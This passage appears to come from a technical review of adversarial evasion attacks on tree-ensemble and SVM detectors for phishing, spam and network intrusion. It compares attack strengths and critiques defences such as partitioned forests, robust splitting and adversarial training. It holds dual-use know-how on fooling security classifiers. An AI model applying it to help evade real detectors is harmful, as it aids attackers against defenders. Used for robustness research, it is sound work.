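Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to change, and eᵢ means that only feature i changes. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. The method needs two queries per feature and assumes that f is smooth.

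**Square Attack** (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also uses scores but not slopes. It runs a random search, which proposes a random change, keeps it if it helps, and tries again. It is named after the square patches of pixels it alters in images. The order of columns in a table is arbitrary, so a patch there is just a group of features. In the L∞ version, every altered feature moves up or down by the full budget. With a budget of 0.10, x₁ becomes either 0.45 or 0.65, so a random first guess disguises the example row half the time.

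**HopSkipJump** sees only labels. As Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe it, the attack starts from a row that already has the wrong label and repeats three steps:

1. Search along the line towards the original row until the label is about to change back.
2. Query random points around that place and use their labels to estimate which direction leads away from the boundary.
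3. Step in that direction, then search towards the original row again.

The first search starts from (0.20, 0.10), which all three trees classify as benign, and stops at about (0.50, 0.79), a straight-line distance of 0.12 from the original. The labels nearby depend only on x₁, so the attack lowers x₁, say to 0.40. The next search stops at about (0.50, 0.86), which is 0.06 from the original. The smallest possible distance is 0.05.

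### The same models under each attack

The table gives accuracy on unaltered rows and the robustness index under each attack:

| Data set | Model | Unaltered | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
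| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.949 for the forest under ZOO on UNSW-NB15, but a second table has 0.809, which supports the lower figure.)

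Someone who tested only with ZOO would choose XGBoost over the random forest on all four data sets. Under Square Attack, the forest does better on three of the four, though the differences on NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021 are small. Under HopSkipJump, the forest does better on phishing and UNSW-NB15, XGBoost does much better on HIKARI-2021, and the two tie on NF-ToN-IoT.

Square Attack gave the lowest index in all eight rows, and Rajhans and Khawarey recommend it as the main test for tree ensembles. They also advise treating the score under the strongest attack as the main result. That score is only an upper limit on robustness, because different attacks may succeed on different samples. If Square Attack disguises 60 of 100 samples and HopSkipJump disguises 40, including 20 that Square Attack missed, an attacker who can try both gets 80 past the model. The published averages don't show how much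 the successes overlap.

Square Attack and ZOO ran on only 300 test rows per data set, and HopSkipJump on only 120. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 300 rows and about 4.6 with 120, so the forest's lead of 0.022 on NF-ToN-IoT is too small to mean much. Each figure in the table also comes from a single run. Rajhans and Khawarey used five random seeds to repeat one comparison, between XGBoost's scores under ZOO and Square Attack. The gap averaged between 0.534 and 0.575 on the four data sets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035, so that result is reliable. They don't report the same check for the forest.

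### Why small steps find nothing on a flat score

ZOO's nudges are usually too small to cross any of a tree ensemble's thresholds. For the row (0.55, 0.90), it would compare x₁ = 0.5501 with x₁ = 0.5499. All three trees vote malicious at both values, so the estimated slope is zero. The same happens with x₂, so the estimates give the attack no direction to move in, even though the boundary is only 0.05 away.

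A larger nudge would help. With h = 0.04, the lower query is at 0.51, where tree B votes benign, so the slope correctly shows that lowering x₁ lowers the score. But Rajhans and Khawarey's version of ZOO nudges each feature only forwards. If that means upwards, it would miss the thresholds at 0.50 and 0.52 however large the nudge.

According to Rajhans and Khawarey, the direction of each step is essentially random when the estimates are close to zero. XGBoost's 0.980 on the phishing data is therefore better read as evidence that it tolerates small random changes. ZOO's changes still shifted the feature attributions that analysts use to interpret an alert, so the attack did move the rows, but not far enough in the right directions to change many labels.

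More trees can make the score less flat. Suppose 100 thresholds on one feature are spread evenly over four standard deviations. They are 0.04 standard deviations apart on average, so two queries 0.0002 standard deviations apart have a 0.5% chance of falling on opposite sides of a threshold. With 1,000 thresholds, the chance is 5%. The score still changes in steps, but the steps are smaller and closer together, so the estimated slopes contain some information.

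Rajhans and Khawarey credit the forest's averaging for this. But XGBoost also adds up many trees, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. Depth may matter as much. On the phishing and UNSW-NB15 data, both models had 200 trees, but the forest's could be 12 levels deep and XGBoost's only 6. A 12-level tree can hold up to 4,095 tests, while a 6-level tree can hold up to 63. The forest's trees were also deeper on the other two data sets. Nobody trained the two models at the same depth, which would have separated the explanations.

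ZOO was also an unreliable test of forests, despite their averaging. On UNSW-NB15, the forest scored 0.806 under ZOO but 0.184 under Square Attack. That gap of 0.622 is about as large as XGBoost's gap of 0.618 on the phishing data, the paper's main example of misleading robustness.

Bagged trees also have flat scores, as does a bag of SVMs that reports only its vote share. If a gradient-based attack fails against either, that is weak evidence of robustness.

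### Would more queries have rescued ZOO?

The attacks got unequal numbers of queries, but the imbalance favoured ZOO. In each of its 20 steps, ZOO made one query per feature plus one more, for a total of 980 queries for each row and budget on the phishing data. Square Attack had 150. HopSkipJump used 20 random samples in each of 8 rounds, plus the queries for its line searches.

Rajhans and Khawarey also varied ZOO's effort directly. In one test it estimated slopes for between 12% and 100% of the features, and in the other it took between 20 and 200 steps:

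| Phishing data | Index with least effort | Index with most effort |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, more features | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| XGBoost, more steps | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Random forest, more features | 0.957 | 0.926 |
| Random forest, more steps | 0.843 | 0.820 |

Extra effort made ZOO slightly stronger against the random forest but no stronger against XGBoost. On UNSW-NB15, using more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above its 0.299 under Square Attack.

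They conclude that the failure on the phishing data comes from the flat surface and not from a shortage of queries. Their evidence against a shortage of queries is strong, but they did not vary the size of the nudge, which determines whether a query crosses a threshold at all. A coarser ZOO that nudged in both directions might have done considerably better.

HopSkipJump avoids the flat-score problem, but its theory also assumes a smooth boundary. A tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat faces that meet at corners, and the attack can get stuck where every nearby path first leads further from the original row. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* found that, on a boosted model of handwritten digits, HopSkipJump's changes were on average 8.36 times as large as the true minimum, compared with 2.07 times for the search designed for trees. If a row's nearest evading neighbour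 were 0.05 away, a change 8.36 times as large would be 0.42, and a test with a limit of 0.30 would wrongly count the row as safe.

HopSkipJump and Square Attack give results for the forest within 0.012 of each other on the phishing data, which has 48 features, but 0.660 apart on UNSW-NB15, which has 43. The number of features can't explain why the gap is so much larger on UNSW-NB15, though Rajhans and Khawarey think HopSkipJump falls behind mainly when there are many features. Their explanation does fit NF-ToN-IoT, which has only ten features and where the two attacks nearly agree.

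Square Attack can also miss successful evasions inside the budget, because it always moves features to the edge. For example, a forest might label a row benign only when x₁ is between 0.44 and 0.50. Starting from 0.55 with a budget of 0.10, the attack tries 0.45 and succeeds. With a budget of 0.20, it tries 0.35 and 0.75, and both fail. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy under an ideal attack can never rise with the budget. If measured accuracy does rise, the attack has missed some successful evasions.

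An adaptive test of a forest would use an attack that relies on the forest's split thresholds. The exact and leaf-based searches do this, but Square Attack and HopSkipJump do not. Even Rajhans and Khawarey's lowest figures therefore probably overstate how well these models resist a well-informed attacker who can edit the row just as freely. The same figures may understate resistance to a real attacker, because all three attacks changed every feature independently and could produce records that no real connection would generate.

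### Repeated steps that do worse than one

Misleading results also occur on smooth models. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the full budget in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps within the budget, recalculating the gradient each time. PGD should normally be the stronger attack, but it looked weaker in Rajhans and Khawarey's earlier paper. On the phishing data, a neural network's accuracy fell to 30% under FGSM at a budget of 0.30 but stayed near 72% under PGD.

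The settings explain most of this. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so no feature could move by more than 0.10, however large the budget was. In the later paper they varied the step size on UNSW-NB15, where FGSM gave an index of 0.713:

| PGD step size | Furthest that ten steps can reach | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
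| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD overtook FGSM at the first step size that could reach the whole budget of 0.30. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute PGD's weaker performance at smaller step sizes to the repeated clipping of steps that overshoot a small budget. However, they write that ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.30, when the total is 0.10. Their recommendation to divide the budget by the number of steps would still solve the problem.

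*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a similar oddity for a linear SVM on handwritten digits. The table shows the percentage of images each model still classified correctly. Without an attack, the SVM classified 90.5% correctly and the random forest 94.3%.

| Budget | SVM, FGSM | SVM, PGD | Forest, FGSM | Forest, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75.8 | 78.0 | 67.4 | 59.7 |
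| 0.02 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| 0.05 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 41.6 | 42.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

The SVM did slightly better against repeated steps at every budget. These results are averages of three runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two attacks overlap at every budget except 0.01. The preprint suggests that small steps stall because the gradient vanishes or oscillates once a row has crossed the boundary. This doesn't seem to fit the hinge loss, which with two classes is flat for rows safely on the correct side and keeps rising after they cross. The comparison is less straightforward with ten classes, and the preprint did not test its explanation.

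For a two-class linear SVM, the best attack within an L∞ budget moves every feature by the full amount, unless a feature reaches the end of its permitted range first. A single FGSM step does this, so the attack needs no search and repeated steps can at best match it. If repeated steps do worse, the attack has not used its whole budget, and the SVM is no more robust than the single step showed.

The forest's columns make it look much harder to evade than the SVM at budgets of 0.05 and above, but much of this apparent advantage probably reflects how poorly the attack transferred. The attack on the SVM used the SVM's own gradients, whereas the forest was tested on rows made to evade a logistic regression surrogate. When Kantchelian and colleagues used an exact search for the smallest evading changes on a similar digit task, the forest could be evaded with smaller changes than either of their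 logistic regression models.

### Comparing an attack with random noise

An attack can also have a high evasion rate without choosing its changes well. If random changes of the same size fool the model nearly as often, the rate reflects the model's general fragility more than the attack's method. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* included the noise control mentioned at the start for this reason. On N-BaIoT, a collection of botnet traffic from internet-connected devices, the evasion rate against XGBoost was 64.7% at a budget of 0.50. Choosing the direction of the changes accounts for at most 39 percentage points of that.

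XGBoost's flat score has no usable gradient, so the attack trained a neural network to imitate XGBoost's probabilities. The network agreed with XGBoost on 98% to 99% of unaltered rows. The attack followed the network's gradient for 50 steps, then tested the altered rows on XGBoost itself. Because this is a transfer attack, 64.7% is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve with the same budget.

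The control matters most clearly for TabICL, a model that reads labelled example rows each time it makes a prediction. On CIC-IDS2017 traffic, the attack beat noise by 35 points at a budget of 0.05 but by less than one point at 0.50. Without the control, the high evasion rate at 0.50 would have looked like a success for the attack.

The noise was milder than the gradient attack, although both had the same budget. It moved each feature by a random amount between −ε and ε, so the average change was half the budget, while a gradient attack tends to move most features by the full ε. Part of the 39-point gap may therefore come from the size of the changes. A stricter control would move every feature by the full ε in a random direction. Another would give the noise several attempts per row, as in Alhajjar and colleagues' random attack.

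### What accuracy leaves out

Neither work reports how much malicious activity evaded detection. The evasion rate on N-BaIoT counts every correctly classified row whose predicted label changed under attack, so it combines missed attacks with false alarms. Rajhans and Khawarey report only accuracy, and they attacked test samples from both classes, aiming for any wrong label.

The results confirm that the attacks also altered benign rows. Half of the phishing data is benign. If the attacks had left those rows alone, XGBoost would have kept classifying nearly all of them correctly, and its accuracy could not have fallen much below 49% at any budget, but its index under Square Attack was 0.362. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's accuracy fell almost to zero at budgets above 0.167, which is possible only if it also misclassified nearly all the benign rows.

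With equal numbers of both classes, accuracy is (detection rate + 1 − FPR) / 2, and very different failures can produce the same value:

| Accuracy | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 80% | 100% |

The first detector misses every malicious row, while the third still catches most of them but blocks every legitimate row. A test of evasion should alter only the malicious rows, as most attackers would, and set each model's threshold at a stated false positive rate on unaltered rows. It should then report the detection rate at each attack budget. This allows the models to be compared at the same false positive rate, which comparing their accuracy does not guarantee.

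The published indices give only rough bounds on the detection rate. For the forest on the phishing data, an index of 0.793 under Square Attack means the detection rate, averaged over the budgets, was at least 59%. For XGBoost, an index of 0.362 means the average FPR exceeded the average detection rate by about 28 percentage points, so the average detection rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 72%.

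## Forests designed to resist evasion

In an ordinary random forest, a few strong features are used for splits in most of the trees, so an attacker who changes them can change many trees' votes at once. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, measured how often features recurred across trees trained on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails with 57 features such as the frequency of certain words and symbols. They trained 100 trees. Nine features appeared in at least 80 of them, and 22 appeared in at least half.

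### Penalising the features that most trees use

Yang and Chen's weighted random forest trains two forests. The first shows how much an attacker could gain from each feature. For a single test in a tree, they calculate

d = |p_left − p_right| × n/N

where p_left and p_right are the malicious shares of the training rows on the two sides of the test, n is the number of rows that reach it, and N is the size of the training set. If 1,100 of 2,000 rows reach a test and its two sides are 10% and 90% malicious, d is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. (The paper prints 0.88 for this example, twice what its formula gives.) A feature's overall value is its highest d in each tree, averaged over the trees.

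When the second forest compares splits, it multiplies each feature's score by exp(−r × d/c), where c measures how hard the feature is to change and r sets the strength of the penalty. With r = 1.5 and c = 1, a feature with d = 0.53 keeps 45% of its score, and one with d = 0.01 keeps 98.5%. A heavily penalized feature can still be chosen for a split, but only if its original score is clearly higher than the others'. If r is too large, the trees rely too heavily on features that used to be unimportant, and attackers can target those instead.

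A second version adds randomness at prediction time. It groups trees that share features and randomly draws a few from each group to classify each new row. On Spambase, it drew five trees from each of ten groups.

The simulated attacker first altered 50 malicious rows, replacing one randomly chosen feature at a time with its average value in benign rows, and noted which change finally made the classifier label each row benign. The attacker then changed features in order of how often they had been decisive. The second data set in the table contains network traffic collected at Kyoto University, with 14 features.

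| Measure | Random forest | Weighted forest with random choice of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase: evasion rate with 4 changes | 64% | 35% |
| Kyoto: evasion rate with 3 changes | 95% | 55% |
| Spambase: average changes needed | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Kyoto: average changes needed | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The evasion-resistant forest detected unaltered malicious rows at close to the same rate as the ordinary forest. Yang and Chen say only that every model's FPR was below 10%, so the two forests' FPRs could still differ greatly. The attack was also fairly weak, since it changed features in the same order for every row. A search tailored to each row would probably need fewer changes to evade either forest.

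Yang and Chen also derived a worst-case bound. They count the trees in which a feature lies on a path to a malicious leaf. Changing that feature can remove at most that many of a row's malicious votes. If the count is 80 in a forest of 100 trees, a row would need 130 malicious votes to guarantee that it is still classified as malicious after the change. This is more votes than the forest has, so the bound provides no guarantee. A useful guarantee requires a low count for every feature.

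### A separate set of features for each tree

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, keep the counts low by design. They divide the features at random into equal sets that do not overlap, and train one tree on each set. Changing k features can then affect at most k trees, however large the changes are. If v of the T trees vote correctly, the prediction is safe as long as

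v − k > T/2

If 9 of 11 trees vote correctly, 3 changes still leave a majority of at least 6 correct votes, but 4 changes may leave only 5.

Eleven trees with a few features each make a rather weak forest, so Calzavara and colleagues repeat the process with new random divisions and pool all the trees. Nine rounds produce 99 trees. Each feature appears in at most one tree per round, so k changes can affect up to 9k trees. A row with 81 correct votes is as safe as the earlier row with 9 out of 11, because three changes leave at least 54 correct votes, still a majority, while four may leave only 45.

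The method uses 2b + 1 sets to resist b changes, so a majority of the trees always remains untouched. The label can still be wrong, because some of the untouched trees may have been wrong from the start. With 11 sets, five changes leave six trees untouched, but if two of those were already wrong, only four correct votes are certain.

Calzavara and colleagues tested the forests by searching every relevant combination of changes, so their figures do not depend on the strength of a particular attack. The table shows accuracy on Spambase when an attacker can change zero, one or two features. Each forest had about 100 trees.

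| Forest | Features available to each tree | No changes | 1 change | 2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | all | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Random subspace method | 20% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Partitioned, 3 sets | 33% | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Partitioned, 5 sets | 20% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Partitioned, 7 sets | 14% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Partitioned, 9 sets | 11% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
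| Partitioned, 11 sets | 9% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The partitioned forests resisted evasion far better than the ordinary one, but they were less accurate on unaltered email. With 11 sets, the error rate was 14% instead of 4%. The loss of accuracy depends on how many useful features can be divided among the sets. In an ordinary forest on Spambase, 26 of the 57 features accounted for 90% of the total importance, so each of 11 sets gets only two or three of them.

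The random subspace method did almost as well as the partition when each tree had the same share of the features. At 20%, the two were within 0.02 of each other on Spambase and on the two smaller data sets, wine and breast cancer. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving each tree fewer features, while the partition adds the guarantee. Tree size may also have contributed. Trees in the partitioned and random-subspace forests had at most eight leaves, and so at most seven tests, whereas those in the ordinary forest could grow without limit and use many more features.

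Calzavara and colleagues do not report false-positive rates. The ordinary forest's accuracy of 0.18 under attack shows that their attacker altered legitimate email as well as spam. About 61% of the emails are legitimate, so an attack on spam alone could not have pushed accuracy much below 0.57.

The exhaustive search becomes too slow when the attacker can change many features, so Calzavara and colleagues also calculate a quick lower bound on accuracy. For each row, they assume that changing a feature flips every correct tree that tested it on the way to a leaf. They add up the trees affected by the most damaging features and check whether a correct majority would remain. On the breast cancer data, with two changes allowed, the bound for the forest with 11 sets was 89.2% and the true accuracy was 90.0%. With three sets, the bound was 0% because two features can affect two thirds of the trees,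 but the true accuracy was 67%. In *Robust Tree Ensemble against Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis on the same method, Marcuzzi (2019) reports that the bound for one change was below the true accuracy by about 1.6% on breast cancer, 1.7% on wine and 8% on Spambase.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) extends the idea to ensemble members of any kind, which could include SVMs. Sampling features had already helped SVM detectors of malicious PDFs, but without a guarantee. The 2023 method also covers poisoning, because members share no columns, even during training.

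The guarantee covers a fixed number of changed features, but one action by a real attacker can change several. In the botnet experiments, altering four quantities changed as many as nine of the 20 features. Protecting a majority of trees against nine changes would take 19 sets, or about one feature per tree. A defender could reduce the number of trees affected by one action by putting features that depend on each other in the same set, but Calzavara and colleagues divided the features at random.

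### Choosing thresholds with the attacker in mind

Partitioning limits how many trees a feature can affect, while robust splitting tries to make each tree harder to fool with small changes. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with ten points and two possible splits. One split classifies 80% of the points correctly, but every point lies so close to the threshold that an attacker could push it across with a small change, which lowers the worst-case accuracy to zero. The other split classifies 70% correctly, and changes of the same size cannot reduce that.

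Ordinary training would choose the 80% split. Robust training scores each candidate split as if an attacker had moved the rows near the threshold to whichever side does the most harm. Finding the worst combination of moves can take too long, so Chen and colleagues approximate it. For classification trees, they move rows until the mix of classes on the two sides is as similar as possible. For boosted trees, they compare four cases: leave the nearby rows alone, send them all left, send them all right, or swap their sides.

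They also tested the method on random forests, using the exact search to find the average smallest L∞ change that fooled each one:

| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Smallest change, ordinary | Smallest change, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.244 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes | 76.0% | 75.3% | 0.072 | 0.154 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 98.3% | 98.6% | 0.121 | 0.341 |

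The attacker needed changes 1.6 to 2.8 times as large to evade the robust trees as to evade ordinary ones, and the robust trees were almost as accurate. Chen and colleagues allowed the robust trees to be two levels deeper on the breast cancer and digit data.

None of these three data sets concerns security. The only results for web spam are for boosted trees, where robust splitting appeared to double the average distance, from 0.024 to 0.049, while errors rose from 0.8% to 1.7%. Those distances came from an attack that can miss the smallest change. Zhang and colleagues later found an exact minimum of 0.0008 for what appears to be the same ordinary model, about a thirtieth of the attack's figure, so the doubling is weak evidence of greater robustness. On the HIGGS particle-physics data, robust splitting lowered the boosted model's accuracy from 76.0% to 70.9%, a larger drop than in the forests.

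Later methods describe the attacker more precisely. *Treant* (2019) grows each tree to minimise its loss under attack, and lets the user write rules for which features an attacker can change and how much each change counts toward the attacker's limit. This makes training slow. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduced GROOT, which trains about 100 times faster than Treant. In GROOT, the user can fix a feature, allow it only to rise, or limit how far it moves. The user can also specify that the attacker changes only malicious rows, which suits a spam filter.

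GROOT scores splits by Gini impurity, the chance that two rows drawn at random from the same side have different labels, averaged over the two sides and weighted by size. Suppose 10 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails reach a node. A split on links puts 8 legitimate emails on one side and 2 legitimate and 10 spam emails on the other, but 5 of the spam emails are close enough to the threshold to cross it. A split on message length puts 7 legitimate and 2 spam emails on one side and 3 legitimate and 8 spam emails on the other, with no spam near the threshold.

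| Split | Impurity, unaltered | Impurity, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Message length | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In a spam filter, GROOT splits on message length instead of links, which an ordinary tree would use. Because impurity rises to a single peak as more spam crosses the split, a short formula gives the worst-case impurity. The defender can also set the fraction of spammers expected to adapt, and can give up less accuracy if most are not expected to.

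Vos and Verwer developed GROOT for single trees, but Gerlach and colleagues note that the same rule can be used to build every tree in a forest. The trees are still trained independently, so many may split on the same robust feature. An attacker who can change that feature without limit may then flip many votes at once, the attack that partitioning guards against.

### Training on attacked rows

A defender can also add altered rows to the training data without changing the learning algorithm. Kantchelian and colleagues tried this with boosted trees in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* and called it adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to fool the current ensemble as badly as possible. They then trained that tree on both the original and the altered images, with the correct labels.

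After 1,000 rounds, the test error had fallen from 0.25% to 0.20%, with trees of depth 6 instead of 4. The hardened model was the hardest of all to evade by number of changed pixels, ahead even of the RBF-SVM, but it was easier to evade than the original boosted trees when changes were measured by L1, L2 or L∞.

The exact search had not finished after a day on the hardened model, so Kantchelian and colleagues limited it to an hour and used the smallest change found in that time. The true minimum may be smaller, so the model may resist pixel changes less well than it appears to. A longer search could only worsen its other results, which are already bad.

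Chen and colleagues suggest that the early trees were the cause, because they never trained on the altered images from later rounds and stayed in the ensemble as weak points. By using robust splitting from the first tree onward, they raised the average smallest L∞ change on the same digits from 0.064 to 0.315. But weak early trees do not explain why the model improved on one measure and got worse on the other three. Vos and Verwer conclude more simply that the attack used in training has to match the one expected later. The altered images had a few pixels changed by any amount, so the trees did not train on small changes to many pixels.

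In a random forest, the trees do not build on one another, so the defender attacks a finished forest and retrains it. Rajhans and Khawarey did this with Square Attack. They altered training rows by up to 0.30 standard deviations per feature, added a quarter as many altered rows as there were originals, and trained new models. The table shows the robustness index under Square Attack, which is accuracy averaged over budgets up to 0.30:

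| Model and data | Before | After | Change in accuracy on unaltered rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, phishing | 0.372 | 0.755 | −0.001 |
| Random forest, phishing | 0.769 | 0.720 | −0.004 |
| Random forest, UNSW-NB15 | 0.184 | 0.340 | −0.007 |

XGBoost gained most on the phishing data, and its index on UNSW-NB15 also rose, by 0.075. The random forest improved on UNSW-NB15 but remained easy to evade, with an accuracy of only 7% at the full budget. Under other attacks, the forest's index rose by just 0.006 (ZOO) or not at all (HopSkipJump), whereas XGBoost's index on the same data set rose under both.

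On the phishing data, retraining made the forest slightly worse under all three attacks. Rajhans and Khawarey think a budget of 0.30 was too aggressive for a model that was already fairly robust, and recommend trying smaller budgets. Chance may also explain part of the drop. The forest's index before retraining is given elsewhere in the paper as 0.793 instead of 0.769, a difference half as large as the apparent harm from retraining. These figures, too, combine missed attacks with false positives.

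### Choosing the classifiers at random

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (RESSAP), from June 2026, combines different feature sets with a random choice of classifiers for each query. It starts from a trained model, in this case an SVM, and gives each feature two scores. Importance is the feature's share of the accuracy lost when each feature's values are shuffled in turn. Robustness is 1 minus its share of the accuracy change when each feature receives a little random noise. The feature's resilience is the sum of the two scores, which is high when the model's accuracy depends on the feature but changes little with small errors in it.

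RESSAP then trains several classifiers on the top-ranked features, adding noise to the training rows. It chooses half of the feature sets by resilience ranking and the rest by importance or robustness alone. For each query, RESSAP picks a third of the classifiers at random and adds up their probabilities.

The test used 600 synthetic rows with ten features. A row's label depended only on whether its distance from zero was above the median. The rows didn't represent emails, files or network connections, and the test didn't include a random forest for comparison. The last column gives the share of rows for which the attack needed more queries than it did against the SVM.

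| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Attack success | More queries than the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 94.2% | 100% | – |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% | 78.1% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% | 61.4% |
| Without random choice | 96.5% | 35.6% | 65.5% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% | 68.3% |

RESSAP was more accurate than the SVM and much harder for this attack to evade. Choosing classifiers at random contributed little, since using all of them every time raised the attack's success by only three percentage points. Feature selection mattered far more, although the feature sets overlap heavily, unlike those in a partitioned forest. They range in size from one feature to all ten, and each takes the top features of its ranking, so the most resilient feature appears in at least half of the sets.

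The attack does not appear to have adapted to the randomness. It used a multi-line search, which follows several directions through the feature space and locates the boundary along each one by repeated halving. Halving needs consistent answers, but RESSAP draws different classifiers, so a row near the boundary can pass once and fail the next time, and one misleading answer sends the search to the wrong half. An adaptive attacker would repeat each query and take the majority answer, but the paper does not describe any such repetition. If a row passes in 70% of draws, a single query is misleading 30% of the time, while the majority of 25 queries is misleading less than 2% of the time.

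An attacker can also aim for rows that pass in most draws. Suppose RESSAP draws three of ten classifiers, all equally confident. A row that fools six of the ten passes in 67% of draws, and one that fools eight passes in 93%. A spammer might need less, because a message that passes a third of the time has a 70% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts.

The search failed on nearly two thirds of rows even without the random choice, and repeating queries would not explain those failures. The paper does not state the attack budget. If there was no limit, the attacker could have copied a benign row, so the failures would reflect a weakness in the search rather than the strength of the ensemble. The paper acknowledges that synthetic data may not capture real applications and that it did not compare RESSAP with other robust designs.
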